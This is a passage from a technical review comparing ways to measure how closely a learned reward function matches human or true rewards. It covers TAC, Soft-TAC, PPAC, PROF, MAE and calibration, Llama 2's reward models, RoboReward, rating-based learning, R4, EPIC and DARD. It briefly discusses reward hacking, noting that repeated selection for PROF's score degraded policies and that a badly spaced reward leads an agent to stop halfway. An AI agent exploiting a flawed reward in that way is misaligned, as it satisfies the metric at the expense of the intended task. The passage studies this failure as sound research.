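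Tau doesn't give extra weight to the top of the list. If a ranking of the same five trajectories is correct except that the best two are swapped, nine of the ten pairs are right and tau is 0.8. Swapping only the worst two also gives 0.8. nDCG@3 drops to 0.96 when the best two are swapped but stays at 1 when the worst two are.

Which behaviour is preferable depends on what the reward function is for. If a robot only picks the best from a list of planned movements, the swap at the bottom is harmless. If the reward function will be used to train a policy from scratch, the bottom of the list may matter a great deal, because an untrained policy produces mostly poor movements and can improve only if the reward function distinguishes bad movements from worse ones. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* similarly argues for measuring the whole order when an agent's performance during learning matters.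 *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* adds that agreement over the whole ranking means much only if the set of test trajectories is large and diverse.

Converting ratings to pairs produces large data sets. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) converted other researchers' ratings of two simulated robots, an arm that reaches for a target (Reacher) and a one-legged hopper (Hopper). In Reacher, seven people gave 155 to 159 ratings each, which became 8,880 to 11,181 pairs per person.

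These numbers make the evidence look stronger than it is. One careless rating among 159 can put as many as 158 pairs in the wrong order, which could not happen if a person had judged each pair separately. Treating the pairs as independent therefore makes the margin of error much too small.

Muslimani and colleagues discarded pairs with equal ratings, which removed between 11% and 27% of each person's possible pairs across the two tasks, depending on how evenly the person used the grades. Discarding these pairs is reasonable if the scale was too coarse to show a difference. But if the person considered the two movements equally good, a reward function that puts a large gap between them is wrong, and the test will not detect the error.

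### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which keeps the ties. It is Kendall's tau-b, calculated between a person's preferences and those implied by a reward function:

$$\sigma_{\mathrm{TAC}} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward function agree, and $Q$ is the number on which they disagree. $X_0$ is the number of pairs that only the reward function ranks as tied, and $Y_0$ is the number that only the person ranks as tied.

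Suppose an expert gives movements A, B, C and D the scores 5, 3, 3 and 1, and the reward function ranks them B, A, C, D. There are six pairs. The reward function reverses A and B, the expert has tied B and C, and the other four pairs agree. So $P = 4$, $Q = 1$, $X_0 = 0$ and $Y_0 = 1$, and

$$\sigma_{\mathrm{TAC}} = \frac{4 - 1}{\sqrt{5 \times 6}} \approx 0.55$$

Discarding the tied pair would give 3/5, or 0.60, and keeping it in the denominator without tau-b's correction would give 3/6, or 0.50. The reward function is the same in all three cases, so a reported value means little unless the report also states how it handles ties.

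Tau-b usually can't reach 1 when a learned reward function is compared with Likert scores. The reward function almost never gives two trajectories exactly the same return, but an expert with five grades ties many pairs. In the example, a reward function that ordered all five untied pairs correctly would still get only 0.91. With 60 ratings spread evenly over five grades, the maximum is 0.90. If a researcher converts ratings to preferences and finds a TAC of 0.88, the reward function may therefore be nearly perfect.

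*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of TAC without the correction for ties, on comparisons that always have a winner. In this case, TAC is pairwise accuracy on another scale. An accuracy of 75% becomes 0.5, and 90% becomes 0.8.

TAC can also compare uncertain outcomes by using expected returns. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* gives the example of a car whose reward function assigns a return of 10 to a successful drive, 0 to staying parked and −50 to a crash. A driver who succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected return of 4, so the reward function ranks that driver above the parked car. Most people would rather leave the car parked. Only this one of the six pairs of options is ranked wrongly, which gives a TAC of 0.67. The reward function would have scored perfectly on a test that used only the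 three certain outcomes, because ranking them can't show that the crash penalty is too small.

### Do practitioners choose better with TAC?

The researchers who proposed TAC tested it with 11 people who work with reinforcement learning. Each participant repeatedly chose between two reward functions for a small grid world, in which an agent has to eat as often as possible but cannot eat while it is thirsty. Participants also received a ranking of 12 trajectories, presented as a domain expert's, with video clips. In one condition they saw only this material and the reward functions. In another they also saw each function's TAC, and in a third they saw the TAC and a plot of where the rankings differed. Each participant made four choices in each condition.

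| Condition | Better function chosen | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| With TAC | 93% | 1.96 |
| With TAC and plot | 95% | 1.83 |

Participants took about half as long with TAC as without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison also excludes the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories. Most participants liked the plot best. Two liked TAC alone least because a single number gave them too little detail.

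The researchers ranked the 12 trajectories themselves, without a domain expert, by the number of time steps in which the agent was not hungry. They used the same number to decide which reward function was better, so TAC gave participants a summary of the measure used to judge their choices. A real expert's preferences would contain mistakes and match that measure less closely.

The two reward functions in most pairs also differed greatly in quality. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse function scored below 2 on average, while agents trained on the better one scored between about 30 and 52. The best possible policy scores about 96. The study did not test whether TAC can separate two good reward functions. Perhaps more strikingly, practitioners without TAC did only somewhat better than chance when they tried to tell a workable reward function from a nearly useless one by reading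 its numbers.

The 2026 study by Muslimani and colleagues is a harder test. Its 11 participants, all reinforcement learning practitioners, had to set the eight weights of a reward function themselves, for landing a simulated spacecraft between two flags. This time the preferences came from one of the researchers, who watched 148 pairs of video clips without seeing any numbers and picked the better landing in each. Five participants saw the returns that their weights gave to both trajectories in each pair, so they could check the agreement by hand. The other six saw the same returns plus the TAC.

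Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad in 63% of attempts in the TAC group and 20% in the control group, but results varied widely within each group. In the control group, four participants' agents never landed on the pad, and the fifth participant's did so 99% of the time. In the TAC group, the success rates were 100%, 100%, 99%, 60%, 17% and 0%. The difference between the groups was just significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), and one more successful participant in the control group could have made it non-significant. Average workload was 2.81 with TAC and 4.07 without.

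TAC also did not predict success closely. The craft landed every time with one participant's weights, which had a TAC of 0.62, but never with another's, which had a TAC of 0.68. The study supports using TAC as a guide when adjusting weights, but it does not give a TAC threshold above which a reward function is safe to use.

### Training a reward function to agree

Participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average with TAC, and 50 times without it. Muslimani and colleagues therefore looked for a way to let an algorithm maximise TAC. They replaced the count of pairs with a smooth approximation, Soft-TAC:

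$$\tilde{\sigma}_{\mathrm{TAC}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} y_k \tanh\left(\alpha \left[R(\tau_k^{(1)}) - R(\tau_k^{(2)})\right]\right)$$

Here $y_k$ is 1 if the person preferred the first trajectory of pair $k$ and −1 if they preferred the second. The hyperbolic tangent rises smoothly from −1 to 1. As $\alpha$ grows, it approaches a step function, and the sum becomes a count of right and wrong pairs again. The training loss is one minus this value.

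The Soft-TAC loss differs from the log-loss mainly on pairs that the reward function gets badly wrong. If the rejected trajectory's return is higher by 5, the log-loss falls by about 1 for each unit the gap shrinks, so the pair strongly affects the weights. With $\alpha = 1$, the Soft-TAC loss falls by only about 0.0002 per unit, so the pair has almost no effect. This helps when the person made a mistake on that pair, but when the person was right and the reward function started out badly wrong, the comparison does little to correct it.

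Muslimani and colleagues prove that mislabelled pairs do not change which reward functions minimise the expected loss, provided each pair is more likely to be labelled correctly than incorrectly and some reward function fits all the correct labels. But the proof applies in the limit of infinite $\alpha$, where the loss becomes a count again and gradient-based training cannot work. The experiments used $\alpha = 1$, so the theorem is more useful for understanding the motivation than the results.

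| Task and measure | Soft-TAC | Log-loss | Default reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, share of landings on the pad | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Reacher, return | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 |
| Hopper, return | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |
| Gran Turismo 7, lap time in seconds | 270.7 | 277.7 | 276.0 |

Only the difference in Gran Turismo, a racing simulator, is statistically clear. The preferences there came from lap times rather than from people, and the algorithm learned a single weight, for progress along the track. The weight was 7.0 with Soft-TAC and 0.5 with the log-loss. The researchers traced this difference to a group of pairs that the reward function could not order correctly. With the log-loss, these pairs cancelled out the effect of the correctly ordered ones.

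In the three tasks with human preferences, the difference between the two losses was much smaller than the gap between either learned reward and the default one. In Hopper, both losses gave about 40% of the default reward's return. Better agreement with the available comparisons would probably not close that gap by itself.

### Reference orderings that need fewer human judgements

Comparisons take time, and some researchers have tried to get a reference ordering from something other than a person. Ma and colleagues used a vision-language model, which can process both video and text. In their system, a language model writes many candidate reward functions for a racing agent in Gran Turismo. Fully training one agent takes about ten days on a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles and a graphics processor, so the system first calculates each candidate's TAC and trains only the best. The vision-language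 model supplies the preferences by comparing footage and recorded data from every pair of trained agents.

This rests on the hypothesis that such models can tell good driving from bad as well as people can. The filter also can't help at the start, because there are no comparisons until the system has trained its first agents. A person still gives written feedback on the best agent of each round.

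Wang, Ou and colleagues present the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC) in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*. They start from a small number of comparisons and generate the rest of the ordering. They use the comparisons to sort trajectories into a preferred group and a rejected group. An algorithm trains a first policy to imitate the rejected group, and uses the preferred group to estimate how valuable each action would be to an expert. It then produces a sequence of policies, each choosing the valuable actions a little more often than the one before. If the calculations are exact, each policy is better than its predecessor, and the last one matches the expert.

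To test a reward function, the researchers run every policy from the same starting states, average the returns that the function assigns, and compare the resulting order with the known one. They use Spearman's rank correlation, which for $K$ policies without ties is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_{k=1}^{K} d_k^2}{K(K^2 - 1)}$$

where $d_k$ is the difference between policy $k$'s places in the two rankings. Because the differences are squared, large displacements count heavily. With five policies, swapping two neighbours gives 0.9 and swapping the best with the worst gives −0.6. Kendall's tau would be 0.8 and −0.4.

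Wang and colleagues compared PPAC with TAC on a grid world in which an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They built reward functions of known quality by adding a bonus for an irrelevant second goal. The results are averages over ten versions of the task:

| Reward function | TAC | PPAC |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| True reward with potential shaping | 1.00 | 0.98 |
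| Small bonus for a second goal | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Large bonus for a second goal | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Constant reward | −1.00 | −0.94 |

The experiment doesn't really support their conclusion that pairwise preferences are too coarse to separate reward functions of similar quality. In each version of the task, TAC used only five trajectories from a fully trained agent and five from a half-trained one, and even a flawed reward function can order such pairs correctly. PPAC used a graded series of five policies. Kendall's tau on the same five policies would also have fallen for the flawed functions, since every change in a ranking reverses at least one pair. The richer test set is a more likely explanation for PPAC's advantage than the switch from pairs to lists.

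The constant reward in the last row contains no information, yet its score is not close to 0, probably because the trajectories differ in length. A constant positive reward gives longer trajectories higher returns, and in this task the better agent finishes sooner.

PPAC assumes that all preferred trajectories come from a single policy that is optimal under the true reward, and that all rejected trajectories come from one other policy. Wang and colleagues consider this plausible in practice, and it holds in their experiments, where they chose the two policies. But it fits ordinary comparisons badly. A person often picks the better of two poor movements, and a movement that an expert would score 3 would be preferred to a 2 and rejected against a 4, so it would belong to both groups. The method also needs a simulator or a robot to run the generated policies. Wang and colleagues acknowledge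 that with few comparisons, the estimate of the expert's values becomes unreliable and the policies may no longer improve in order.

Sun, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *PROF*, do without comparisons altogether. They have a language model write reward functions as code and rank these with the help of one expert demonstration. Their dominance score is the average of two shares:

$$S = \frac{p_{\mathrm{data}} + p_{\mathrm{noisy}}}{2}$$

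Here $p_{\mathrm{data}}$ is the share of unlabelled trajectories in a data set whose return does not exceed a threshold. The threshold is the demonstration's return plus a tolerance of 1%, in case the data set contains other expert trajectories. $p_{\mathrm{noisy}}$ is the share of noisy copies of the demonstration whose return is below the same threshold. The researchers make these copies by adding small random errors to the demonstration's observations and actions. If 90% of the data set and 80% of the noisy copies meet these conditions, the score is 0.85.

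This assumes that the demonstration is at least about as good as everything in the data set, and that small errors make it worse. The first assumption held in the experiments because Sun and colleagues used the trajectory with the highest return under the original reward as the demonstration. The second is less certain because they added the noise to the recording without rerunning the simulation, so some of the copies may be movements that no robot could make.

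The score also doesn't measure how a reward function ranks ordinary trajectories against each other. A function that gives the demonstration 1 and everything else 0 gets a perfect score. A function that gives 1 for every step also gets a perfect score because of the tolerance, provided that no trajectory in the data set is more than 1% longer than the demonstration. It gives the demonstration and the noisy copies identical returns, all below the threshold. A language model with a description of the task is unlikely to write such a function, so in practice much of the quality control may come from the model rather than the score.

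Some evidence suggests that the dominance score stops being informative when reward functions are repeatedly selected for it. Sun and colleagues let the language model revise its reward functions over several rounds and always kept the one with the highest score so far, so the best score could never fall. The trained policies' performance, however, peaked after one round of revision on simulated walking and running robots and after two rounds on harder maze tasks, then declined. The researchers suggest that further rounds add little information and risk reward hacking.

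## Matching the scores themselves

Comparisons do not record whether both movements were bad, and neither does a test of order. A reward function can rank a set of movements perfectly even if all of them would break the eggs.

This is harmless if the robot has to carry out one of the movements anyway, but it matters if the robot could stop and ask for help, if a filter has to discard answers below a threshold, or if someone wants to know how much of a task is finished. In these cases, the number has to mean the same thing from one task to the next, so some researchers define fidelity as closeness to the expert's scores themselves.

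### Two models with the same ranking

Suppose an expert gives five movements the scores 1 to 5, and two models predict those scores:

| Expert's score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 4.9 |

Both models rank the movements perfectly, so Kendall's tau and nDCG are 1 for each. But suppose the robot carries out only movements with a predicted score of at least 4. With model A, it carries out the two that the expert rated 4 and 5. With model B, it also carries out the ones rated 2 and 3.

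The usual measure of this difference is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between the predicted score $\hat{l}_i$ and the expert's score $l_i$:

$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} |\hat{l}_i - l_i|$$

Model A has an MAE of 0.16 and model B 1.40. A model that output 3 every time would have an MAE of 1.20, lower than model B's, although it cannot rank anything. MAE also treats the steps between grades as equal, which is doubtful for single Likert ratings.

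Pearson's correlation is high whenever the predictions rise roughly linearly with the expert's scores, even if they are far from those scores. Model B's correlation is 0.99. Stretching its scores about fourfold around their average and moving that average to 3 reduces its MAE to 0.13, below model A's. A modest number of ratings is enough to fit this correction, but rescaling cannot correct a wrong order.

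A model is calibrated if the trajectories to which it gives a score of $v$ have an average expert score of $v$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,l \mid \hat{l} = v\,] = v$$

This definition concerns only averages. In the example, the model that always answers 3 is perfectly calibrated, so calibration means little without a measure of error or ranking.

The spacing between scores also matters in training, for the same reason the size of the car's crash penalty did. Suppose a reward model gives 1 for a failed task, 4.5 for a half-finished one and 5 for a finished one. An agent that tries to finish, succeeding 80% of the time and failing otherwise, averages 4.2, so it does better by always stopping halfway, which scores 4.5. With an expert's scores of 1, 3 and 5, stopping halfway would score only 3, so the agent would try to finish.

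### The Llama 2 check

Reward models for chatbots usually learn from comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, and such comparisons don't determine the absolute level of the scores. If every answer to one prompt gets 3 extra points, the difference between any two of their scores stays the same, and so does the training loss. In principle, a reward of 2 could therefore mean an excellent answer to one prompt and a poor answer to another.

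In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) tested how well the reward models behind Meta's Llama 2 chatbot could score single answers. Three annotators rated answers on a 7-point Likert scale, and the researchers plotted the average reward at each rating, separately for helpfulness and safety. The average reward rose with the rating, and they concluded that the models were well calibrated overall, even though they had been trained on pairs of answers.

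The plot suggests that the rewards carry information about absolute quality. But it shows the average reward for each rating, while someone applying a threshold needs the likely rating for a given reward. The plot's shaded band, which covers one standard deviation on either side of the average, is also wide.

The width matters because the averages can rise steadily even when the reward is a poor guide to a single answer's rating. Suppose the average reward rises by 0.1 from one rating to the next, with a standard deviation of 0.2 at both. If the rewards are normally distributed, an answer with the higher rating gets the higher reward only 64% of the time. The spread may come from the reward model, from disagreement between annotators or from differences in reward level between prompts, and the plot cannot separate these causes.

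The chatbot's training did depend on the level of the safety score. The reward came from the safety model if the researchers had tagged the prompt as risky or the answer's safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, it came from the helpfulness model. On test data, 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, and the threshold caught 55% of all unsafe answers. Adding 0.2 to every safety score wouldn't change any rankings, but it would put every answer above the threshold.

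The safety model learned from a ranking loss and an extra loss that taught it to separate safe answers from unsafe ones. The extra loss raised its pairwise accuracy only from 63.7% to 64.5%, but it raised the share of unsafe answers caught at a threshold of 0.5 from 73.0% to 90.4%. This is good evidence for testing scores as well as order, since pairwise accuracy barely changed despite a large improvement. The extra loss also makes the safety half of the plot weaker evidence that training on pairs is enough.

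Another change made the scores harder to interpret. Annotators had marked how much better the preferred answer was, and Touvron and colleagues used this to add a margin $m$ to the loss for each pair:

$$\ell = \log\left(1 + e^{r_{\text{worse}} - r_{\text{better}} + m}\right)$$

The margin was larger for clearer preferences. It improved accuracy on clear pairs but pushed the rewards towards two extremes. The researchers recommended further work on calibration because reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such shifts.

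### Robot reward models that give scores

A reward model can also learn to predict the scores directly. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained vision-language models to watch a video of a robot's whole attempt at a task and rate the final state from 1 to 5. The grades have the same definitions for every task:

| Score | Final state |
|---|---|
| 1 | No change relevant to the task |
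| 2 | A small but insufficient change |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements violated |
| 4 | Right place and intent, with one minor requirement missed |
| 5 | All requirements met |

Such a rubric makes a 4 mean the same thing for opening a drawer as for moving a cup, which a bare scale from worst to best does not. The steps between scores may still be unequal.

The researchers chose five grades after an experiment with simulated robot arms. The robots learned almost as quickly from a learned progress score as from the simulator's true reward, but much more slowly from a learned success-or-failure score. A continuous progress score worked about as well as five grades, but people find five grades easier to apply consistently.

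Most public robot recordings show successes, so Lee and colleagues had to create failures. They kept a video and changed the instruction. A robot that puts a pepper in a pot, for example, makes only partial progress if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf. They also cut successful videos short. AI models proposed and filtered the labels for the changed instructions. For the test set, a person then confirmed each label or discarded the example. Confirming a proposed score is easier than choosing one, and discarding doubtful cases probably makes the test easier than real use.

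The test set of 2,831 examples also includes 1,000 from RoboArena, a collection of real robot attempts that human evaluators had scored from 0 to 100. The researchers converted these scores to the five grades. They tested 22 models, including these four:

| Model | MAE, all data sets | MAE, RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, before this training | 0.892 | 0.847 |
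| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

RoboReward 8B has the lowest error in both columns. Its training reduced the overall error by 0.227 but the error on RoboArena by only 0.079. Part of the larger reduction may come from the model learning how the researchers' own procedure assigns labels.

The errors also vary widely between data sets, which the averages don't show. RoboReward 8B has an MAE of 1.394 on recordings of one two-armed robot, and GPT-5's error ranges from 0.283 to 1.366. A predicted 4 is therefore much more reliable on some robots than on others, even with a common rubric.

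Lee and colleagues also looked at whether lower error leads to better policies. In simulation, they trained policies on reward models taken from different stages of training, and the accuracy of the reward model correlated with the policy's performance at r = 0.83. They then trained a real robot arm on two tasks and ran 20 trials of each:

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
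|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person judging success | 75% | 90% |

The reward model with the lower error produced the better policy on both tasks. But a reward model usually gets better at ranking as its error falls, so these results don't show that matching the scores matters more than ranking trajectories correctly.

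### When scores and comparisons disagree

*TrustRoboReward*, from August 2026, measures scores and comparisons separately. It measures scores as 100 × (1 − MAE/4), where MAE is the mean absolute error, so a perfect model gets 100 and one that is always wrong by four grades gets 0. For comparisons, a model takes two attempts at the same task as input and outputs win, lose or tie.

| Model | Measure for scores | Correct comparisons |
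|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 77.95 | 60.86% |
| TrustRoboReward 4B | 75.98 | 83.18% |

The two measures favour different models. The first also makes models look closer to perfect than they are, much as nDCG does. If the five grades are equally common, a model that always answers 3 scores 70 on the first measure.

The gap in comparisons is harder to interpret. RoboReward 8B learned only to give scores, so it may do badly because comparisons are unfamiliar. Counting how many pairs its own scores put in the correct order would be a fairer test of its ranking. RoboReward 8B's scores and comparisons agree 56% of the time on average across robot videos and written answers about them, against 72% for TrustRoboReward 4B.

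The researchers then compared the models' judgments with detailed human ratings of 1,000 randomly chosen test instances. For the TrustRoboReward model, Spearman's correlation with the ratings was 0.42 when it gave scores and 0.55 when it made comparisons. The RoboReward model's correlations were 0.38 and 0.49. With 1,000 instances, each correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.02 to 0.03, so TrustRoboReward's lead of 0.04 in scoring may be due to chance. The advantage of comparisons over scores is larger, and it held for every model in the study. Coarse grades alone probably don't explain this advantage, since five evenly used grades would still allow a correlation of 0.98.

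The training labels had the same problem. Another AI model had supplied both the scores and the comparisons, and 20.15% of the comparisons reversed the order of the scores. The researchers trusted the comparisons more and edited the scores to fit. Suppose the comparisons rank four videos from worst to best, and their scores in that order are 1, 3, 2 and 5. The two middle scores are the wrong way round, so the method replaces both with their average, 2.5, rounded up to 3.

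If the comparisons are right, then before rounding, the edited scores are at least as close to the true scores as the originals were. Any bias in the comparisons passes into the scores. The method removes contradictions partly by creating ties. For example, the comparisons put one of the two middle videos above the other, but both now have a 3.

### Learning from ratings

A robot can learn a reward function from people's ratings without a large video model. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a person watches one short clip at a time and assigns it to a class, such as bad, neutral or good. The algorithm rescales the predicted returns so that the lowest in the data is 0 and the highest is 1. It then sets boundaries between the classes so that each class contains as many clips as the person assigned to it. If the person called four of ten clips bad, the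 first boundary lies between the fourth and fifth lowest returns.

With boundaries $B_0, \ldots, B_n$, the model gives a clip with rescaled return $\tilde{R}$ this probability of belonging to class $i$:

$$Q(i) = \frac{e^{-k(\tilde{R} - B_i)(\tilde{R} - B_{i+1})}}{\sum_{j=0}^{n-1} e^{-k(\tilde{R} - B_j)(\tilde{R} - B_{j+1})}}$$

The probability is highest for the class whose boundaries enclose the return, and a larger $k$ concentrates more of the probability on that class. The training loss for a clip is $-\log Q(i)$, where $i$ is the class the person chose.

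Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, object that this loss ignores the order of the classes, although a 3 is closer to a 4 than to a 1. The objection seems overstated, because the loss is still higher for larger mistakes. With five equal classes and $k = 30$, a clip with a return of 0.5 falls in the middle class. The loss is 0.48 if the person chose that class, 1.68 if they chose the next one up and 5.28 if they chose the top one.

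The rescaling also removes the absolute level, which is a more serious limitation. The best clip in the data always has a return of 1, even if the rater called every clip bad. That judgement appears only in the boundaries, not in the reward function. The alternative from Wu and colleagues partly fixes this by adding a squared-error loss that ties each rating to a fixed target value. It outperformed the original method in six simulated tasks, but the ratings came from manually set reward boundaries, so they lacked the inconsistency of human raters.

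White and colleagues tested their method with twenty participants, who spent 30 minutes giving ratings and 30 minutes giving comparisons, in random order. They gave about 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons. Policies trained on the ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better. However, participants could only rate clips as good or bad, and a five-point scale might well take longer.

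R4, the method from *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, does without boundaries. At each step, the algorithm picks one trajectory from each of the $n$ classes, ranks them by predicted return, and compares the rank $k_i$ with the class $c_i$, counting both from 0:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} (k_i - c_i)^2$$

If three trajectories belong to classes 1, 2 and 0 but have ranks 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67. In practice, the algorithm uses a smooth approximation of the ranks, similar to how Soft-TAC smooths the count of pairs.

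If the ratings contain no errors and the ranks are exact, the reward functions that minimise this loss are exactly those that put every trajectory in a higher class above every trajectory in a lower one. The earlier method can fail to recover the person's true reward function because it pulls all returns in a class towards the middle of that class. R4 gains its guarantee by using only the order of the classes, so changing the labels "terrible, bad, mediocre" to "good, very good, excellent" would not affect what it learns. R4 therefore doesn't produce calibrated scores either.

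R4 also lets raters choose how many classes to use. In a study with eight participants, the number ranged from 4 to 12. R4 can use these ratings because it needs only their order, but one person's 3 can't be compared with another's. With 100 ratings per person, R4 produced better policies than the earlier rating-based method in both tasks, with average returns of −27.7 against −44.6 in Reacher and 1,410 against 724 in Hopper. The study did not include a method based on comparisons.

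The researchers compared R4 with such a method, PEBBLE, using simulated feedback. They measured how well each learned reward function agreed with the built-in reward by TAC, and how much built-in reward the trained agents earned:

| Simulated task | TAC, R4 | TAC, PEBBLE | Return, R4 | Return, PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 0.72 | 0.47 | 737 | 246 |
| Cheetah, running | 0.60 | 0.88 | 748 | 464 |
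| Humanoid, standing | 0.63 | 0.35 | 537 | 30 |

On the cheetah task, PEBBLE's reward function ranks trajectories more accurately, but R4's agent earns far more reward. One possible reason is that the researchers calculated TAC on trajectories from training. Agents trained by different methods produce different trajectories, and some sets are easier to rank than others. R4 also received more information per label. Its first 40 simulated ratings on this task used a scale of up to 17 classes, whereas each of PEBBLE's labels recorded only which of two clips was better.

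## Comparing with a known reward and with behaviour

The cheetah agents' true reward could be measured because the simulator has its own reward function. Some researchers think measures of fidelity should be developed mainly in settings where the true reward is known. People give few labels and make mistakes, so a test based on their labels may reflect the labels as much as the reward function. Ma and colleagues found that TAC reliably predicted which racing agents would win later comparisons only above a certain number of preferences. They tested this with 400 preferences, but their system collected ten per round for at most four rounds, which was probably too few for its filter to help much.

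A known reward function can label any number of trajectories without error. Researchers can also use it to separate mistakes that could change an agent's behaviour from differences that could not, such as multiplying every reward by ten. A good measure should ignore the harmless differences.

### Training a policy and scoring it

The most direct comparison is to train a policy on the learned reward function and add up the true reward the policy earns. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) call this the rollout method in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, after the trajectories (rollouts) that a policy produces. The regret is how far this total falls short of the best policy's total. If the best egg-carrying policy has a true return of −8 and the trained policy gets −13, the regret is 5.

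As Casper and colleagues warned, this method can blame a reward function for a failure of training.

It can also pass a reward function that is wrong. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C. A learned reward function that ranks them A, C, B still sends the agent to A. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's last choice.

Something similar happened in their experiments with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which learns a reward function from demonstrations and trains a policy alongside it. In a maze where the agent had to get around a wall, the AIRL policy had a true return of −5.43, close to the −5.19 of a policy trained on the true reward. A new policy trained from scratch on the finished reward function got −27.3. The reward function seems to have been reasonable only for the movements the AIRL policy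 made.

### EPIC: comparing rewards without a policy

Gleave and colleagues propose comparing the two reward functions directly, using the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). EPIC compares them over transitions, which are single steps from a state $s$ through an action $a$ to a next state $s'$. The researcher chooses a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of transitions, such as those made by an agent acting at random.

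The calculation begins by removing potential shaping from each reward function:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\, \bar{m}$$

Here $m(x)$ is the average reward for a step out of state $x$, with the action and the next state drawn independently at random, and $\bar{m}$ is the average of $m$ over random states. A higher potential at $s$ lowers $m(s)$ and the reward for the actual step by the same amount, so subtracting $m(s)$ from that reward cancels the effect. The term for $s'$ likewise cancels the effect of the potential at $s'$.

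Suppose a reward function consists only of shaping, with a potential of 0 at the near end of the table and 10 at the far end, and $\gamma = 1$. Moving from near to far earns a reward of 10, moving back earns −10, and staying put earns 0. If the random draws pick each end half the time, the average reward is −5 for steps that start at the far end, 5 for steps that start at the near end, and 0 for all steps together. The adjusted reward for moving from near to far is 10 + (−5) − 5 − 0 = 0, so the formula removes the shaping reward completely.

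EPIC then turns the correlation between the adjusted rewards into a distance:

$$D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(R_A, R_B) = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Here $\rho$ is Pearson's correlation between $C(R_A)$ and $C(R_B)$ on transitions from $\mathcal{D}$. Rescaling either function by a positive factor does not change $\rho$. The distance is 0 for a perfect correlation, 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for a perfectly negative one. It rises quickly as the correlation drops below 1, and is already 0.22 at a correlation of 0.9.

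EPIC can detect differences between reward functions that rollouts don't reveal. Gleave and colleagues built two reward functions for a small grid world, Path and Cliff, that have the same best policy when every move goes as intended. If the floor is slippery, the best policy for Cliff takes a detour to avoid the risk of falling. Rollouts on a dry floor would make the functions look equivalent, but their EPIC distance is 0.27.

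The main theoretical result is an upper limit on regret. Let $\pi_A^*$ and $\pi_B^*$ be the best policies for the two reward functions, and let $G_{R_A}$ be a policy's expected return under $R_A$. Then

$$G_{R_A}(\pi_A^*) - G_{R_A}(\pi_B^*) \le \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A \rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\, D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(R_A, R_B)$$

$\lVert R_A \rVert_2$ measures the typical size of the rewards. $K$ measures how well $\mathcal{D}$ covers what the two policies do. If every transition is at least a tenth as common in $\mathcal{D}$ as it is at any time step under either policy, $K$ can be 10. As the distance approaches zero, so does the regret, even in untested environments, provided that $\mathcal{D}$ covers the transitions that occur there.

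The limit is too loose to use as an estimate. In a grid of nine cells with five possible moves in each, all equally common in $\mathcal{D}$, and a discount factor of 0.99, $K$ can be as high as 45. The limit is then 72,000 times the product of the typical reward and the distance. But no policy's regret can exceed 200 times the largest reward, so if the rewards are all of similar size, the theorem gives a tighter limit only when the distance is below about 0.003.

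The evidence that EPIC is useful at larger distances is therefore experimental. In the maze, two learned reward functions at distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the true one produced nearly optimal policies, while the two AIRL functions, at 0.57 and 0.78, produced poor ones. The distances came from randomly chosen movements, so they can miss a reward function's error in a rarely visited place.

### DARD: leaving out impossible steps

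Because EPIC draws states independently, it needs rewards for steps that no robot could make. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. Real movements include nothing similar, so a neural network trained on them is likely to give that step an arbitrary reward. EPIC counts this as an error even though the reward could never affect the robot's behaviour.

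Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) keeps the correlation step and changes the random draws:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, m_T(s') - m_T(s) - \gamma\, q_T(s,s')$$

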